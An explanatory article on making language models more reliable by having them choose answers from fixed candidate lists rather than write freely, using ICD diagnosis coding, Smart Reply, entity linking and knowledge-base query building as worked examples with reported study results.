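# Replacing free-text answers with choices from a fixed list to make language models more reliable

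## What it means to replace writing with choosing

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, based on how likely each piece is to follow the text so far. When nothing restricts what the model may write, this is called free generation. Free generation is flexible, but it can also produce fabrications, which are outputs that name something that doesn't exist or have no support in the source. For example, a model may cite a court case that never happened or call a software function that nobody wrote. Many tasks don't need free generation. If the acceptable answers form a finite list, called the candidate set, a designer can have the system choose from it instead.

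Diagnosis coding is a task of this sort. After a clinic visit, someone has to translate the note into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for billing and statistics. Its tenth revision has more than 74,000 codes, according to *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*. Suppose a note reads, "Long-standing right heart failure, much worse over the past week, legs swollen to the knee." The correct code in the American version is I50.813. A model that writes freely may well produce it. It may also produce I50.815, which looks just as plausible but does not exist, because the series stops at I50.814.

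We can now give the system ten codes and ask it to choose one. The codes are real and come from a longer table in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026).

| Code | Description |
|---|---|
| I50.810 | Right heart failure, unspecified |
| I50.811 | Acute right heart failure |
| I50.812 | Chronic right heart failure |
| I50.813 | Acute on chronic right heart failure |
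| I50.814 | Right heart failure due to left heart failure |
| I50.82 | Biventricular heart failure |
| I50.84 | End stage heart failure |
| I50.89 | Other heart failure |
| I09.81 | Rheumatic heart failure |
| I11.0 | Hypertensive heart disease with heart failure |

I50.815 is no longer on offer. I50.812 is, though, and for this patient it is wrong.

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, have tried something close to this on 500 real emergency visits. According to Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes*, each model first described the diagnosis in plain words, a search then found ten similar descriptions in a database of more than a million hospital records, and the model chose among them. The group had earlier found that GPT-4 wrote the exact code only 33.9% of the time, according to Healthcare IT News' *LLMs are not ready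 to automate clinical coding, says Mount Sinai study*. Newer models do far better. GPT-5.6-Sol got 81.01% right in a test by Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues (2026), in *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation*, though on shorter, three-character codes. The case for choosing therefore can't rest on GPT-4's low score.

### How a model writes an answer

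A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes writing as a loop in which the program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The program can pick the token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling, or always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

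The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way:

P(answer | input) = P(token 1 | input) × P(token 2 | input, token 1) × …

Suppose the model splits the code I50.813 into "I50", ".81" and "3", and assigns them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 (invented numbers). The code's probability is the product, 0.36. The calculation doesn't use the official register of codes, so I50.815, which doesn't exist, can also get a probability. If the token "5" has probability 0.1 at the last step, I50.815 has probability 0.072, and sampling will return it about seven times in a hundred. Greedy decoding would avoid it here, but not on a note where "5" was the most probable last token.

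These probabilities can also be used to score an answer the model didn't write. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016), a paper on Google's system for suggesting email replies, points out that one can feed in such an answer token by token and read off the probability the model assigns to it. A model trained to write can therefore also be used to choose between given answers.

### Four forms of the redesign

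A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels instead of writing text. A network turns the note into a vector, a row of numbers, and a final layer uses the vector to compute a score for each label. The classifier chooses the label with the highest score. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the usual method is to take an encoder, a language model that outputs vectors instead of text, and train it further on labelled examples. The drawback is that the labels become part of the network, so adding a code requires a new output and more training. The network also has few examples to learn from when a code rarely occurs in the training data.

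An ordinary language model can be used to choose from a list without writing an answer. The program computes the probability of each candidate given the input and returns the most probable one. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the program labels a sentence's sentiment by comparing the probabilities the model gives to "positive" and "negative" as the next token. There is no option to decline, so this is a forced choice. When candidates are several tokens long, the program has to compute the product above for each one, which takes a lot of computation if there are thousands. *Inferring from Logits* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tests shortcuts that estimate every candidate's score from the logits of the first step. The list doesn't have to exist in advance. In the Pangu system, described in *Don't Generate, Discriminate* (Gu, Deng and Su, 2023), a conventional program builds valid plans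 piece by piece, and the language model only scores how plausible each one is.

Retrieval followed by ranking suits lists with too many entries for a slow model to score them all. A fast search compares the input with every entry and keeps the k most similar. A second, usually stronger, model then reorders those k, a step called reranking. *Zero-Shot Entity Linking by Reading Entity Descriptions* (Logeswaran, Chang and colleagues, 2019) used this method to decide which article in a fan-written encyclopedia a phrase refers to. Each encyclopedia had ten thousand articles or more, and a word-matching search selected 64 candidates for each phrase. A slower model then read the phrase in context alongside each candidate's description and scored the pair.

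Constrained decoding lets the model write token by token but, at each step, blocks every token that cannot lead to an allowed output. After "I50.81", for example, the model can only add a digit from 0 to 4. It can still produce the wrong code, but any code it completes will be on the list.

A prompt that only lists the options is none of these, because the model still generates free text and may ignore the list. Listing the options often helps, though. A radiology prompt in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) has room for 100 common codes and tells the model to use only those. Kopanichuk and colleagues put ten codes in a prompt and count any reply outside the ten as no valid prediction. In practice, strong models seldom return codes that aren't on the list. In *Large language models as medical code selectors* (2026), de Almeida, de Camargo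 and colleagues tested 33 models on picking a code from search results, and for most of them invalid codes were close to zero. A designer who wants exactly zero has to add a check that rejects anything off the list, which takes a few lines of code.

### What each form removes

With the ten heart-failure codes, I50.815 would be an out-of-set error, an answer that is not in the candidate set. I50.812 would be a wrong valid choice, an answer that is in the set but incorrect for this input. The difference between a right and a wrong valid choice can be slight. The coding instructions in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) call for an "unspecified" code when the record doesn't support anything more specific, so if the note said only "right heart failure", I50.810 would be correct and I50.813 would be wrong.

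The list can also cause errors. If the search had returned ten codes without I50.813, every available choice would have been wrong. Or suppose the patient's heart is healthy and their legs swelled after a long flight. No heart-failure code is warranted, but a system required to choose from the list will still return one.

All four forms prevent out-of-set errors by construction, provided that retrieval and ranking end by scoring the entries or checking the reply. None of them prevents a wrong but valid choice. Whether the correct answer can be missing depends more on the list than on the form. A classifier or constrained decoder that covers the whole ICD leaves out no code, whereas retrieval deliberately discards all but k codes. No form prevents an unwarranted answer unless the designer allows the system to return nothing or "none of these" (abstention).

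So a fixed list prevents only some fabrication. The model can't output an invented code, but it can still choose a real code that the note doesn't support. That error is arguably harder to catch, because looking up the code in the register won't reveal it.

de Almeida and colleagues give some idea of the proportions. Their models coded 437 short Portuguese expressions in a primary-care classification. Among the incorrect codes, 49% were cases where a correct code was in the search results and the model took another one. In 35% the expression was too vague for any code, and in the remaining 16% the search had missed the right code. The prompt did allow an empty answer, but the models rarely gave one.

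Some designers deliberately still allow free-text answers in certain cases. The pipeline in *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models* replaces a freely written code with one chosen from the ten nearest codes, but it keeps the free answer when the best match falls below a similarity of 0.9. This may preserve a valid answer that is missing from the list, but it also allows invented codes in the cases where the search found the poorest matches.

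### Accuracy as a product

For a system that can only choose from its list, one identity ties the pieces together:

accuracy = coverage × selection accuracy

Coverage is the share of inputs whose correct answer is in the candidate set. For a retrieved list of k items, it is also called recall at k. Selection accuracy is the share of covered inputs for which the system chooses correctly. Overall accuracy is coverage times selection accuracy, because the system can't give a correct answer that isn't on the list.

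Suppose there are 1,000 notes, the lists contain the correct code for 900 of them, and the system picks correctly on 720 of those 900. Coverage is 90%, selection accuracy is 80%, and overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Even perfect selection would give only 90%. If longer lists raised coverage to 95% and selection accuracy stayed at 80%, overall accuracy would rise to 76%. But selection accuracy might fall, because every list would contain more wrong options and the newly covered notes are probably harder. If it fell to 75%, overall accuracy would be 71.25%, slightly below the original 72%.

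Logeswaran and colleagues report both coverage, which is how often the candidate list includes the right article, and selection accuracy, which is how often the model chooses that article when it is listed. Where the phrase in the text was only part of the article's title, the 64 candidates included the right article 88.03% of the time and the model chose it in 75.89% of those cases, so overall accuracy was the product, 66.81%. Coverage fell much further than selection accuracy when phrases bore little resemblance to the title. Compared with phrases identical to the title, selection accuracy fell from 87.64% to 71.46% and coverage from 99.28% to 54.37%, leaving overall accuracy at 38.85%. Perfect selection would have raised that to 54.37%, while perfect coverage would have raised it to 71.46%, provided the model went on choosing as well as before.

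Papers don't always report both selection accuracy and end-to-end accuracy. *LELA* (2026), a more recent system for the same task, reports only selection accuracy on this benchmark, under the name "normalized accuracy". Its lists contain the right article for 68% of phrases, so its end-to-end accuracy would be much lower than the scores it reports.

The identity assumes that every input has a correct answer. It covers inputs that warrant no answer only if "none of these" is on the list, in which case picking it counts as a correct choice.

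### Smart Reply

Choosing from a stored list is older than today's models. Google's Smart Reply, which launched in the company's Inbox email app in November 2015, offered users three short replies to tap. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) reports that the early prototype proposed "I love you" in response to seemingly anything and would suggest meeting tomorrow in three different wordings.

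Kannan and colleagues used a fixed list more to control tone and quality than to prevent fabrication, since a model trained on real mail can rank "your the best!" or "Leave me alone" highly. They started from a few million of the most frequent anonymized sentences, grouped them by meaning, and had human raters check the members of each group. Scoring every stored reply against every incoming email would have been too slow, so they arranged the replies in a trie, a tree in which replies with the same opening words share a branch. They then used constrained decoding, which let the search follow only branches that existed in the trie. When it kept 16 partial replies at a time, the search found the same best reply as exhaustive scoring in 93% of cases.

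They also tried a plain classifier over the stored replies. It ranked the user's actual reply in the top ten 34.5% of the time, compared with 48.3% when the language model scored the replies. One explanation they offer is that the classifier could learn only from emails whose real reply was on the list, a small fraction of the data, while the language model could learn from every email.

The list did not stop the model from favoring "I love you", which is a good sentence and was one of the example groups. Correcting each reply's score for how common the reply is in general helped, because stock phrases lost their advantage. The version in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) kept the fixed set, searched it for the hundred or so best replies, and picked a varied few to show.

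Smart Reply could also suggest no reply. A separate network that used less compute first screened each incoming email, and in the 2016 system it passed about 11% of messages on for suggestions.

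## When choosing is easier than writing

A fixed list stops a model from inventing answers, but it makes a system more accurate only if the model can pick out correct answers that it would have failed to write. There are theoretical reasons to expect that models can do this, and several experiments support it. Other experiments found almost no gain, and much of the difference in results seems to come from what the wrong options look like.

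### From writing to judging

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) link errors in writing to errors in a simpler task, deciding whether a given text is valid. The intuition is that a model whose probabilities don't separate valid text from invalid text will sometimes write invalid text.

The argument concerns base models, which have learned to predict a large body of text (pretraining) but haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants. In its simplest version there is no prompt, every plausible text is either valid or an error, and the training data contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues then define a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid texts, with the same relative frequencies as in the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model's own probabilities serve as the judge, which accepts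 a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. For any base model,

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the probability that the model writes an error;
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the judge gets wrong;
- |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of possible errors;
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. Take all the texts that the judge accepts. The model writes one of them with some probability, and one of them turns up in the training distribution with some probability. δ is the gap between the two.

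Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted texts up or down together would improve the model's predictions, and training usually makes such simple improvements.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error that the judge accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because errors fill half the test and are all equally likely. The model writes each of these errors with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. If the valid texts that the judge rejects make up a share s of the training distribution, they make up s/2 of the test. The total probability that the model puts on all rejected texts must be within δ of s. At most |V|/|E| of this falls on valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least s − δ − |V|/|E|, falls on errors. Adding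 the two parts gives the inequality.

A birthday example can be used to check the inequality. Suppose a model has no information about someone's date of birth and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all, including the correct one. The correct date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The judge accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

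Kalai and colleagues extend the result to prompts and use it to predict error rates for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. This builds on Kalai and Vempala's earlier work. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) used the share of facts seen once to estimate how many facts the training data misses. It also points out that the bound gives no reason to expect a model to make things up where facts follow rules, as in arithmetic, or appear many times, as titles of publications usually do. ICD codes probably belong with the titles, because copies of the register are all over the web. If so, the invented code I50.815 comes from some other weakness, such as limited capacity.

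### What the inequality leaves open

The inequality doesn't make fabrication inevitable in a finished product, because training after pretraining can make δ so large that the bound no longer forces any errors. Kalai and colleagues give an example that anyone could build, a closed design that never hallucinates because it answers only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

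The inequality also doesn't show that choosing from a list is reliable. It shows only that bad judging implies bad writing. Its judge is a threshold on writing probabilities, not a model that reads ten options and picks one. The wrong items in Is-It-Valid are also random errors, whereas a search for heart-failure codes returns close neighbors of the right code. A model could therefore do well on Is-It-Valid and still confuse I50.812 with I50.813.

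*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can judge answers well without being able to write good ones. The proof concerns models that score an answer by how much its probability has risen since the start of a training run. Such a model can learn to score every correct answer above every incorrect one while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor, which might mean going from one in a million to a few in a million. A list would help most in this situation, because it supplies an answer that the model can recognize but would practically never write.

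For short lists, Kalai and colleagues need a different theorem. With one valid answer and one error, as in a true/false question, |V|/|E| equals 1 and the original bound becomes useless. So they assume exactly one correct answer per prompt and at least C choices, and they let the judge's threshold vary. At some threshold,

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·err_iiv

with neither δ nor the ratio. To see why, pick the threshold at random between 0 and 1. The chance that the judge accepts an answer then equals the probability that the model gives it. Correct answers fill half the test, and the judge rejects them with probability err on average, which contributes err/2. The wrong answers fill the other half and share a total probability of err among at least C − 1 options, which contributes at most err/(2(C − 1)). Adding these and rearranging gives the bound.

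A companion theorem applies the same formula to a whole family of models, using the lowest err_iiv that any of them can reach. The paper's example is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction after both, although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". With two choices and an err_iiv of 1/2, the formula implies that the model is wrong at least half the time.

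These theorems also cover a model that samples its answer from a designer's list. If its probabilities carry no information about which option is right, err_iiv is 1/2 and the error rate is at least 1 − 1/C, or 90% with ten options and 75% with four. Shortening the list lowers the error rate even though the model's probabilities are no more informative.

### Easier guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A model that guesses at random among all 365 dates is right about 0.3% of the time. If it instead guesses among four dates, one of them correct, it is right 25% of the time without any knowledge of the birthday.

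The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a model has some of the answers. If it has the answer for a share s of questions and guesses evenly on the rest,

accuracy = s + (1 − s)/C

If a model knows a share s = 40% of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is 40.2% when it chooses among 365 dates and 55% when it chooses among four. Subtracting 1/C from the measured accuracy and dividing by 1 − 1/C, where C is the number of options, recovers s, which takes 55% back to 40%. Lucky guesses are still correct answers, so the shorter list does improve accuracy. But the gain from guessing shrinks as the list grows, and a designer who mistakes it for knowledge will expect too much accuracy when ten options replace four.

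Real options often make guessing easier still, because they contain clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark where chance is 25%, and 41% on its harder successor MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. Without that training, the same model got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that also sees the question may not use these clues, so the figures don't measure how much of an ordinary score comes from them. But they do show that 1/C is too low a baseline for guessing on a test that somebody wrote. A list from a search engine would contain different clues, such as one code being far more common than the rest.

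Chandak and colleagues also compared three ways of asking the same mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 52% when it wrote its answers freely and much higher when it saw all the options together. It scored about 50% when it judged each option separately and got credit only for accepting the right one and rejecting all the others. The advantage of the list therefore came from seeing the options side by side. That is a flaw in a test of what a model can produce, but it is a reason for someone building a coding system to show the model all ten codes at once, provided the right one is among them.

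### Do models judge better than they write?

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) give the best recent evidence that choosing an answer can be easier for language models than writing one. They made up 150 facts, such as a medicine called Hoibalbali that cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

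They found a similar gap in commercial models. When asked for the scores of NBA basketball games from 2013, GPT-5.4 wrote the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Given one true and one false score to check, it would therefore accept only the true one in 70% of cases and only the false one in 2.4%. In the remaining cases it would accept both or neither, and choosing between them at random would bring the total to 84% correct. Blind guessing between two options gives 50%, and correcting for it as above lowers 84% to 68%. This is still well above the 50% from free writing, so easier guessing doesn't explain the whole gain.

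The experiment's result doesn't carry over so easily to longer lists. Suppose the model checks ten scores one by one, nine of them false and each as plausible as the false scores in the experiment. If the judgments are independent, it will accept the true score and reject all nine others only 0.8 × 0.88⁹ of the time, or about 25%. So besides judging each candidate yes or no, the system has to compare the ones that pass.

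The gap between judging an answer and writing it depends on how much training data covers the fact. Davidson and colleagues compared share-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Models could often neither write nor judge the answer when coverage was very thin, as with lottery numbers, and could do both when it was dense. Judging clearly beat writing only when coverage was between these extremes, and more reasoning didn't close the gap. By analogy, a list of diagnosis codes should help least with the most common diagnoses, whose codes a model writes correctly anyway, and with diagnoses so rare that the model can't recognize the right code either.

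Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found more extreme cases in *Inside-Out*. They asked three open models about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. On average, the classifier found 40% more knowledge than any score based on the model's output probabilities, but the gain was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Choosing from an ordinary list can't draw on all of this knowledge, because the classifier needs access to the model's internal activity. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) had found milder cases in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*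 using only output probabilities. When a model wrote something wrong or "unsure", the correct answer was often among its high-probability candidates.

Two older papers suggest the opposite. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on language tasks that asked for either a written response or a choice among candidates. Paid online workers did the choosing tasks and judged whether the written responses were correct. The human written responses were the datasets' reference answers. On 10 of 13 datasets, at least one of the models beat the humans at writing but did worse than them at choosing. Because this is a comparison with people, it doesn't establish that the models chose worse than they wrote. The choosing tasks were also stricter, since only one option counts as correct while many written responses may be acceptable. For a designer,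 the effect of changing the wrong options matters more. When choosing the right summary of a news article, GPT-4 scored 100% if the wrong summaries were off topic and 19% if they were wrong in subtle ways.

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made a more direct comparison, testing 14 models on mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and instruction following. Each model answered the same question several times and then picked the best of its own answers. The researchers compared the score of that pick with the score of one of the answers taken at random. In 54 of 56 experiments, the model's pick did not score significantly higher than the random answer. GPT-4-turbo scored 79.9% with a random answer and 80.1% with its pick on trivia, and 93.6% and 94.3% on grade-school mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 fell from 37.1% with a random answer to 20.2% with its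 pick on trivia.

This objection to lists is weaker than it looks. A model that picks from its own answers can't pick a correct answer it never wrote, so its coverage, in the accuracy identity, is low exactly where a list could help. A register of codes contains the right code whether or not the model would have written it. Jiang and colleagues also reran the trivia test with easier wrong options, replacing each wrong answer with the correct answer to some other question. With these options, picking worked much better than writing.

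How well a model chooses therefore depends heavily on the wrong options, and those that seem plausible to it are the hardest to reject. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge each other's solutions on 12 benchmarks. The judges were less likely to catch errors made by strong models than those made by weak ones. They also recognized correct solutions less often on hard problems than on easy ones. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern using the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American song chart. When asked whether a song held a certain rank in a certain week, models rejected a random top-ten song more reliably than the song that held that rank a week earlier or later.

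A search that returns ten similar codes gives the model wrong options that resemble the correct one. This fits the finding by de Almeida and colleagues that their models often went wrong by passing over a correct code that the search had found. The experiments support giving a model a fixed list when it has trouble recalling the answer. They offer much less support when it has trouble telling similar answers apart, because the list is then full of the alternatives that already confused it.

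### Four questions before closing a task

A designer can ask whether the possible answers can be listed, whether the list includes the right one, whether the model can recognize it, and how much harm a wrong choice from the list would do. The third question needs a test in which the model answers a few hundred inputs with known answers, once in free text and once by choosing from a list. The list needs to include the wrong options that the real system will show, and the results need to be corrected for guessing.

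In diagnosis coding, the answers are already on a list, the ICD. The full list should have a code for nearly every diagnosis, but a search that returns ten codes may miss the right one, and a note may be too vague for any specific code. Models also don't recognize the right code consistently, for the reasons above. The harm a wrong but valid code would do can change the decision about whether to use a list.

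In an invented example, free generation on 1,000 notes gives 800 correct codes, 80 codes that are real but wrong, and 120 that don't exist. With a list, 50 of those 120 become correct and 70 become real but wrong, so accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. Suppose an automatic lookup flags every nonexistent code and a human coder fixes each one in a minute, while a real but wrong code goes unnoticed and later takes twenty minutes of correspondence with an insurer. Free generation then takes 120 + 80 × 20 = 1,720 minutes of work, and the list takes 150 × 20 = 3,000. If the list changes nothing else, it saves time only when it turns more than 95% of the nonexistent codes into correct ones. It looks better if it also corrects many of the 80 real but wrong codes, or if the model may decline to choose. The designer should compare the list with free generation plus a lookup, since the lookup adds almost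 no expense.

**Citing a court case.** Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented cases that they believed were real. Choosing from an up-to-date database of decisions would have prevented that error. But some legal claims have no case to support them, so any choice from the database would be wrong. Recognizing the right answer is also harder here than with a birthday, because the model has to judge whether a decision supports the claim, and related decisions often look alike. A reader who would have noticed that a case didn't exist may also miss that a real one doesn't support the argument. It makes sense to restrict citations to the database and let the model write the argument freely, but someone still has to read each cited case to check that it supports the argument.

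A letter explaining a diagnosis to a patient fails at the first question, because it has to fit that patient's history, and a list short enough for anyone to check would leave out nearly every good letter. *Generation Space Size* (Yu, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks by how many distinct correct outputs they allow, from one for a factual question to an unlimited number for a creative request. Smart Reply could work from a stored list because it offered only short, common responses. For the letter, the designer can still take the drug name, the dose and the date of the next appointment from a list or a record, and have the model write the sentences around them.

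## Building the list of candidates and measuring what it misses

A system that chooses from a list can be right only when the correct answer is on the list, so it makes sense to test the list's coverage before improving the model. The simplest list is a whole taxonomy, such as the ICD, with the system scoring every entry. When that takes too much computation, a search can narrow the taxonomy to the k entries most similar to the input. Some answers, such as database queries, have too many possible forms to list in advance, so a program has to build them piece by piece, offering the model only legal pieces at each step. Each of these methods can lose the correct answer at a different point.

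### Scoring the whole taxonomy

Even with an output for every ICD code, a classifier in practice covers only the codes that appear often enough in its training data. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers with language models that write codes as text, using discharge summaries from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each summary needs a set of codes, so they measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of returned codes that are correct) and recall (the share of correct codes that are returned).

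When only the 50 most frequent codes counted, the best generative model, a 4-billion-parameter model trained for the task, did at least as well as the best classifier, scoring 73.6 against 68.1 on an older dataset and 73.6 against 73.5 on a newer one. With all codes included, the classifier scored higher, with 59.7 against 56.6 and 59.6 against 58.7. These scores pool all the predictions, so common codes dominate them. When every code counted equally, the classifier's scores fell to 28.3 and 23.7, and the generative model's to 20.0 and 21.2. Wang and colleagues point out that a classifier computes a score for every code, whereas a generative model has to produce a rare code unaided.

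These scores are low even though the datasets exclude the rarest codes, those with fewer than ten training examples. The classifier therefore has an output for every code in the test, and coverage is 100% by construction. A hospital would still see patients who need the excluded codes, which the classifier could never return.

### Retrieving the nearest entries

A search doesn't need a separate output for each code. *Multimodal Dual-Encoder Retrieval for Automated ICD Coding* (Bohra and Bohra, 2026) describes a typical design with two encoders. One turns a patient's notes and laboratory results into a vector of 768 numbers. The other turns a code's description and its place in the ICD hierarchy into a vector of the same length. The similarity of a patient and a code is the dot product of their vectors, calculated by multiplying the numbers at each position and adding the results.

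The code vectors don't depend on the patient, so the system computes them once and stores them in an index. For each new patient, it computes one vector, looks up the k most similar codes, and passes them to a language model for reranking. Adding a code to the list only requires computing one more vector.

Training has to bring patients close to their correct codes. For each patient, Bohra and Bohra minimize

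loss = −log( Σ exp(s/τ) over the patient's correct codes ÷ Σ exp(s/τ) over all codes in the batch )

where s is the similarity between the patient and a code, the batch is the group of examples that the system processes together, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The fraction is the share of the total weight that falls on correct codes, and the loss is zero when that share is 1.

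Suppose a patient has one correct code with a similarity of 0.8, and the batch also contains a closely related wrong code at 0.7 and an unrelated one at 0.2 (these numbers are invented). With τ = 0.1, the three weights are about 2,981, 1,097 and 7, so the correct code gets 73% of the total and the related code gets nearly all the rest. The unrelated code barely affects the loss, so the encoders learn little from it. Bohra and Bohra therefore add wrong codes from the same ICD chapter to the batches.

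A search built this way still depends on how the input is worded. Logeswaran and colleagues' word-matching search missed almost half of the right articles when the phrase barely resembled the title. Encoders that compare meanings should do better, but they can still miss a code when a note describes a condition only through its symptoms.

A short list also misses correct answers when an input has more of them than the list can hold. If a hospital stay needs 15 codes and the search returns eight, the list can contain at most 53% of the codes needed. Precision at k, one of the measures that Bohra and Bohra use, doesn't reveal this problem because it is the share of retrieved codes that are correct. It could be 100% with seven of the 15 codes missing.

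### Building answers from legal steps

Suppose someone asks which programs are used for both continuous integration and build automation, two tasks in software development. To answer from a knowledge base, a database of facts about how things are related, a system has to construct a formal query, or plan. Freebase, the knowledge base in Gu and colleagues' experiments with Pangu, contains 45 million entities and 3 billion facts. There are too many possible plans to list, but a program can list every legal way to extend a short plan by one operation, and Pangu builds its plans this way.

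1. An entity linker, a program that matches phrases to entries in the knowledge base, finds the entities that the question mentions. They serve as the starting plans.
2. A conventional program runs each current plan on the knowledge base, checks which relations and types are connected to the results, and lists the legal extensions. An extension can follow a relation, restrict the results to a type, count them, compare numbers, pick the largest or smallest, or combine two plans whose results overlap.
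3. A language model scores how well each extended plan fits the question, and the program keeps the best few.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the best new plan scores lower than the best plan from the previous round. It then returns the best plan so far.

For the software question, the starting plans would be the two genres. The first-round extensions would include everything in the continuous integration genre and everything in the build automation genre. Some entries belong to both, so the second round could combine the two plans, and the third could restrict the result to software. Counting the programs would also be a legal extension, but it should score lower because nobody asked for a number. The search would then stop.

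The table shows F1 scores for answers to three sets of questions. The earlier systems all use a language model to generate at least part of the plan. Gu and colleagues trained BERT-base and the much larger T5-3B for the task. Codex, a model for writing code, received only examples in its prompt.

| System | GrailQA | GraphQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system on each dataset | 78.7 | 34.3 | 78.8 |
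| Pangu with BERT-base | 79.9 | 52.0 | 77.9 |
| Pangu with T5-3B | 81.7 | 62.2 | 79.6 |
| Pangu with Codex, 10 labelled examples | 56.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 |

The gain on GraphQ is large, although the scores are 31.8 and 48.2 in the paper's text and 34.3 and 52.0 in its table. GraphQ has a small training set, and its test questions differ from its training questions. The gain almost disappears on WebQSP, where the test questions resemble the training questions. GrailQA contains both kinds. Pangu with T5-3B scored 78.5 on questions from subject areas absent from training, compared with 73.9 for the best earlier system. On questions like those in training, it scored 88.8 and an earlier system scored 90.6. So choosing helped most when the plans were unfamiliar, and a model that had seen enough similar plans could write them just as well.

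Gu and colleagues also compared methods using the same underlying model, which is a fairer test of choosing against writing. A T5-base model that wrote plans freely was always given the correct relations and types in its input, but with few training examples it still did much worse than Pangu with T5-base, mainly because most of its plans were invalid. ArcaneQA used constrained decoding to keep its plans valid but still did consistently worse than Pangu when both used BERT-base, so preventing invalid plans explains only part of Pangu's advantage.

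Pangu can still lose the correct answer before the model scores anything. Gu and colleagues examined 200 wrong plans from their best version, and in 62% of them the entity linker had missed an entity in the question. If the sample is representative, these misses caused about 15 of the 24 percentage points of error on that dataset. About 5% of questions in two of the datasets, such as one asking for the heaviest film director, had no entity to start from, so Pangu started from a predicted answer type.

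The search can also drop a correct plan if one of its early pieces scores too low. Keeping more plans reduces this risk but takes more computation, since the model has to score every extension. Pangu already took about twice as long as ArcaneQA and used about twice as much memory.

### Splitting the errors of a diagnosis coder

Medical coding shows how to separate errors in the candidate list from errors made by the model that chooses from it. Kopanichuk and colleagues trained classifiers on 8,552 short, labelled diagnoses in Russian to produce a ranked list of three-character ICD codes, then tested the system on another 1,511. Coverage rose quickly with the first few candidates and slowly after that.

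| Candidates on the list | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.32% |
| 3 | 88.15% |
| 5 | 91.00% |
| 10 | 93.05% |

When the language model Qwen3.5-122B picked one code from each list of ten, it was right for 80.41% of all diagnoses. The accuracy identity then gives

- selection accuracy = 80.41 / 93.05 = 86.4%
- errors from missing candidates = 100 − 93.05 = 6.95 points
- errors from failed selection = 93.05 − 80.41 = 12.64 points

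The system miscoded 296 diagnoses. In 105 of these cases the correct code was missing from the list, and in the other 191 it was on the list but the model didn't pick it. Lists that always included the correct code would raise accuracy to 86.4% if the model kept choosing as accurately, while perfect selection from the existing lists would raise it to 93.05%. The selection step therefore has more room for improvement, though human coders might also disagree on some of those 191 diagnoses.

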